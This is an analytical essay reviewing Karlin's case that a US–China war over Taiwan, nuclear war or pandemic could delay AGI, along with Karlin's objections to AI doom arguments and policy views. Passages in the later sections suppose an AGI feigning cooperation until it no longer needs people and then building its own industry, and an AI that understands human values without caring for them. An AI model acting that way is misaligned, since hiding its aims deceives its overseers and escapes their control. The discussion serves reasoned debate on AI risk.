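Karlin's case for a war over Taiwan does not depend on the anthropic shadow. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. If China invaded, Karlin expects the Taiwanese or the Americans to blow up the factories rather than lose them, or China to destroy them if the invasion failed. The next most advanced factories are in South Korea, within missile range. The rest of the supply chain is spread across Japan, the Netherlands, Britain and California, and a great-power war would break it up. Researchers would also find it harder to move between countries, and stock markets would no longer supply the money that drives AI development.

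Karlin thinks Russia has made such a war easier to start. They argue that the Russian state sustained perhaps 250,000 deaths without a political crisis by paying poor, middle-aged men about $30,000 to enlist, and that other aging, wealthy countries could copy the method. By comparison, 649 deaths in the Falklands brought down Argentina's junta. A commenter, Ape in the coat, thought this a good observation but said the method probably needs a population as poor, fearful and apathetic as Russia's. Most developed countries lack one, the commenter said, but the United States seemed to be moving that way.

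Critics point out that the Second World War sped up the development of computers. Karlin replies that the United States could afford the atomic bomb because its economy was three times the size of Germany's, while China's economy today is similar in size to America's. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles every four years, and armies would want the surviving chips for drones. This is a good answer about new chips, but a conventional war might leave existing data centers running, and researchers could keep improving their methods with the chips they had.

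Karlin estimates that a conventional war would delay AGI by perhaps five years, or longer if it produced governments hostile to markets and technology. The estimate assumes that the war comes before AI substantially speeds up AI research. In May 2025 Karlin thought that the leading laboratories had probably not reached that point, but that little time was left. AI now does a growing share of those laboratories' research, so the same war would probably delay AGI by less today.

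After that point, Karlin thinks only a nuclear war or a pandemic linked to AI could still cause a long delay. A nuclear war that destroyed San Francisco, Beijing and many data centers might set AGI back by several decades. Karlin does not think it would cause extinction, since the total explosive power of the world's nuclear weapons is about 5% of its 1980s peak. A pandemic would delay AGI politically, by creating a worldwide taboo against AI. Karlin thinks the public might blame AI for the pandemic whether or not it was responsible.

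The evidence that the shadow is already at work is much weaker. Karlin expects it to produce strange events, populism, conspiracy theories and rising tension between states. But they also write that great disruption is extremely likely before the singularity even without the shadow, so such disruption does little to confirm the theory. Karlin's story about Taiwan has the same problem. In 1968 Morris Chang, who later founded the chipmaker TSMC, brought a Texas Instruments colleague to the island. The colleague was angry that his steak came with soy sauce, and his meeting with the economy minister went badly, yet the company opened a plant there a year later. Karlin suggests that the shadow may have "programmed" this unlikely start, but the industry had to settle somewhere, and luck plays some part in the history of most places.

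Forecasts offer a better test. Karlin cites a 13% chance on Metaculus, a forecasting site, of a US–China war before 2035, and a 12% chance on the betting site Polymarket that China would invade Taiwan before the end of 2025. China did not invade that year, which is consistent with both the market's odds and a skeptic's view. Karlin could conclude from a safe arrival of AGI that alignment was easier than it looked, and nobody would be left to count human extinction against the theory.

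### Karlin's objections to AI doom arguments

Karlin accepts parts of the AI doom argument, including that a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself rapidly, would be dangerous. They also see rivalry between companies and between countries as a danger, because each has a reason to skimp on safety research to stay ahead. The essay does not offer competition among many AIs as a safeguard.

The doom argument depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. Karlin raises the possibility that AGI is "inherently self-aligning" and would quickly solve the coordination problems that an intelligence explosion creates, but they suggest no mechanism. A defender of the thesis would answer that an AI can understand what people value without caring about it, as a skilled con artist does. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than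 AI Alignment*, Beren Millidge argues that people pass on their morals mostly through language and culture, which is why language models already grasp them well. This gives some support to the more modest hope that good goals may be easier to teach, but developers would still have to make the AI act on them.

Karlin gives more attention to the idea that waiting is more dangerous than building AGI soon. They compare the choice to crossing a battlefield, where soldiers should move slowly and mark their path if it is mined, but run if they are under artillery fire. Karlin describes the minefield as the LessWrong consensus, and names Robin Hanson, Michael Woodley and Roko Mijic as critics who think falling fertility and declining genetic quality leave humanity limited time to reach a posthuman future. Reletter lists Mijic as a co-author of Karlin's Substack, but the essay only cites his view,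 and searches found no exchange between him and Karlin on the subject. Karlin does not say which comparison is correct.

The artillery argument rules out a short delay only if the other dangers grow quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AGI built now carries a 20% risk of extinction, and that ten more years of alignment research would reduce this to 15%. Building now gives an 80% chance of survival. Waiting gives 85%, multiplied by the chance that civilization survives the decade still able to build AGI. Waiting is better unless the decade brings more than about a 6% chance of permanent collapse. Falling fertility and genetic decline work over generations, so they are a poor reason to reject a delay of five or ten years, though a better reason to reject a halt of a century or more.

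Karlin also argues that waiting could make AGI more dangerous within a few decades. Machines today depend on people to run mines, factories and power stations. By 2050 the world will be far more automated even if AI progress stops now, so an AGI that arrives after a long wait could build its own industrial base much more easily. An AGI that arrived sooner would need people for longer, which might give them time to notice that something was wrong.

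A defender of delay could reply that an early AGI would still be around in 2050 and would probably have sped up automation by then. It could also cooperate until it no longer needed anyone. People would still have some leverage while the AGI depended on them, but they would have to use it before that dependence ended.

### What Karlin wants done

Karlin's clearest policy view is opposition to militarized AGI in any capacity, which they call "recklessly insane" in a note. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in *Situational Awareness* that the United States race to superintelligence in a project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Under his plan, China would accept American victory in return for a share of the civilian benefits and a promise not to interfere in its politics. Karlin thinks that China could never believe the promise, and that falling behind would push it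 toward espionage and sabotage.

If China cannot trust an American promise of non-interference, it also has little reason to trust an American promise to stop training models under a negotiated AI pause, unless inspectors can check that the training has stopped. Karlin does not discuss inspections or propose any other way to end the race.

The best use of a delay that Karlin describes is to raise human intelligence and solve alignment before AGI arrives. They call this a "safer" biosingularity, and the quotation marks are theirs. Most of the delays in the essay, such as five years from a conventional war, are too short for this. Millidge estimates that large-scale enhancement would take roughly 40 to 50 years to produce benefits, including 15 to 30 before the technology is ready for wide use. A nuclear war might delay AGI for long enough, but it would also wreck many of the laboratories and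 universities needed for the research.

Once the technology worked, enhancement could grow quickly. Millidge calculates that a trillion dollars a year, about what companies spend on data centers, would pay for ten million enhanced children at $100,000 each. But Millidge thinks the neuroscience needed to monitor or correct their minds might allow people to copy a brain's workings into a computer first. AGI would then arrive anyway, so the biological route helps in few situations.

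Karlin has little faith in the other ways of delaying AGI. They expect that a catastrophe large enough to stop AI would bring conspiratorial politics hostile to transhumanism, and that it could kill enough capable people to tip the world into the Age of Malthusian Industrialism. Karlin adds in a note that innovation would eventually restart after poverty had again begun to select for intelligence and thrift, making AGI possible in a harsher world with less interest in alignment. They suspect that the centuries in between would be "wasted" because nobody would be working on the problem. Karlin sees the AI race as dangerous but does not consider stagnation a safe alternative, which helps explain why the essay describes how AGI might be delayed without calling for a delay.

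Karlin recommends that individuals practice stoicism and make contingency plans for a great-power war, perhaps including a long stay in Latin America. They compare the anthropic shadow to prophecy in fiction, where attempts to avert doom only hasten it and warnings change nothing. This fatalism does not follow from Karlin's argument. Even if the present world will probably survive, it may survive because some people worked on alignment or persuaded governments to slow down.
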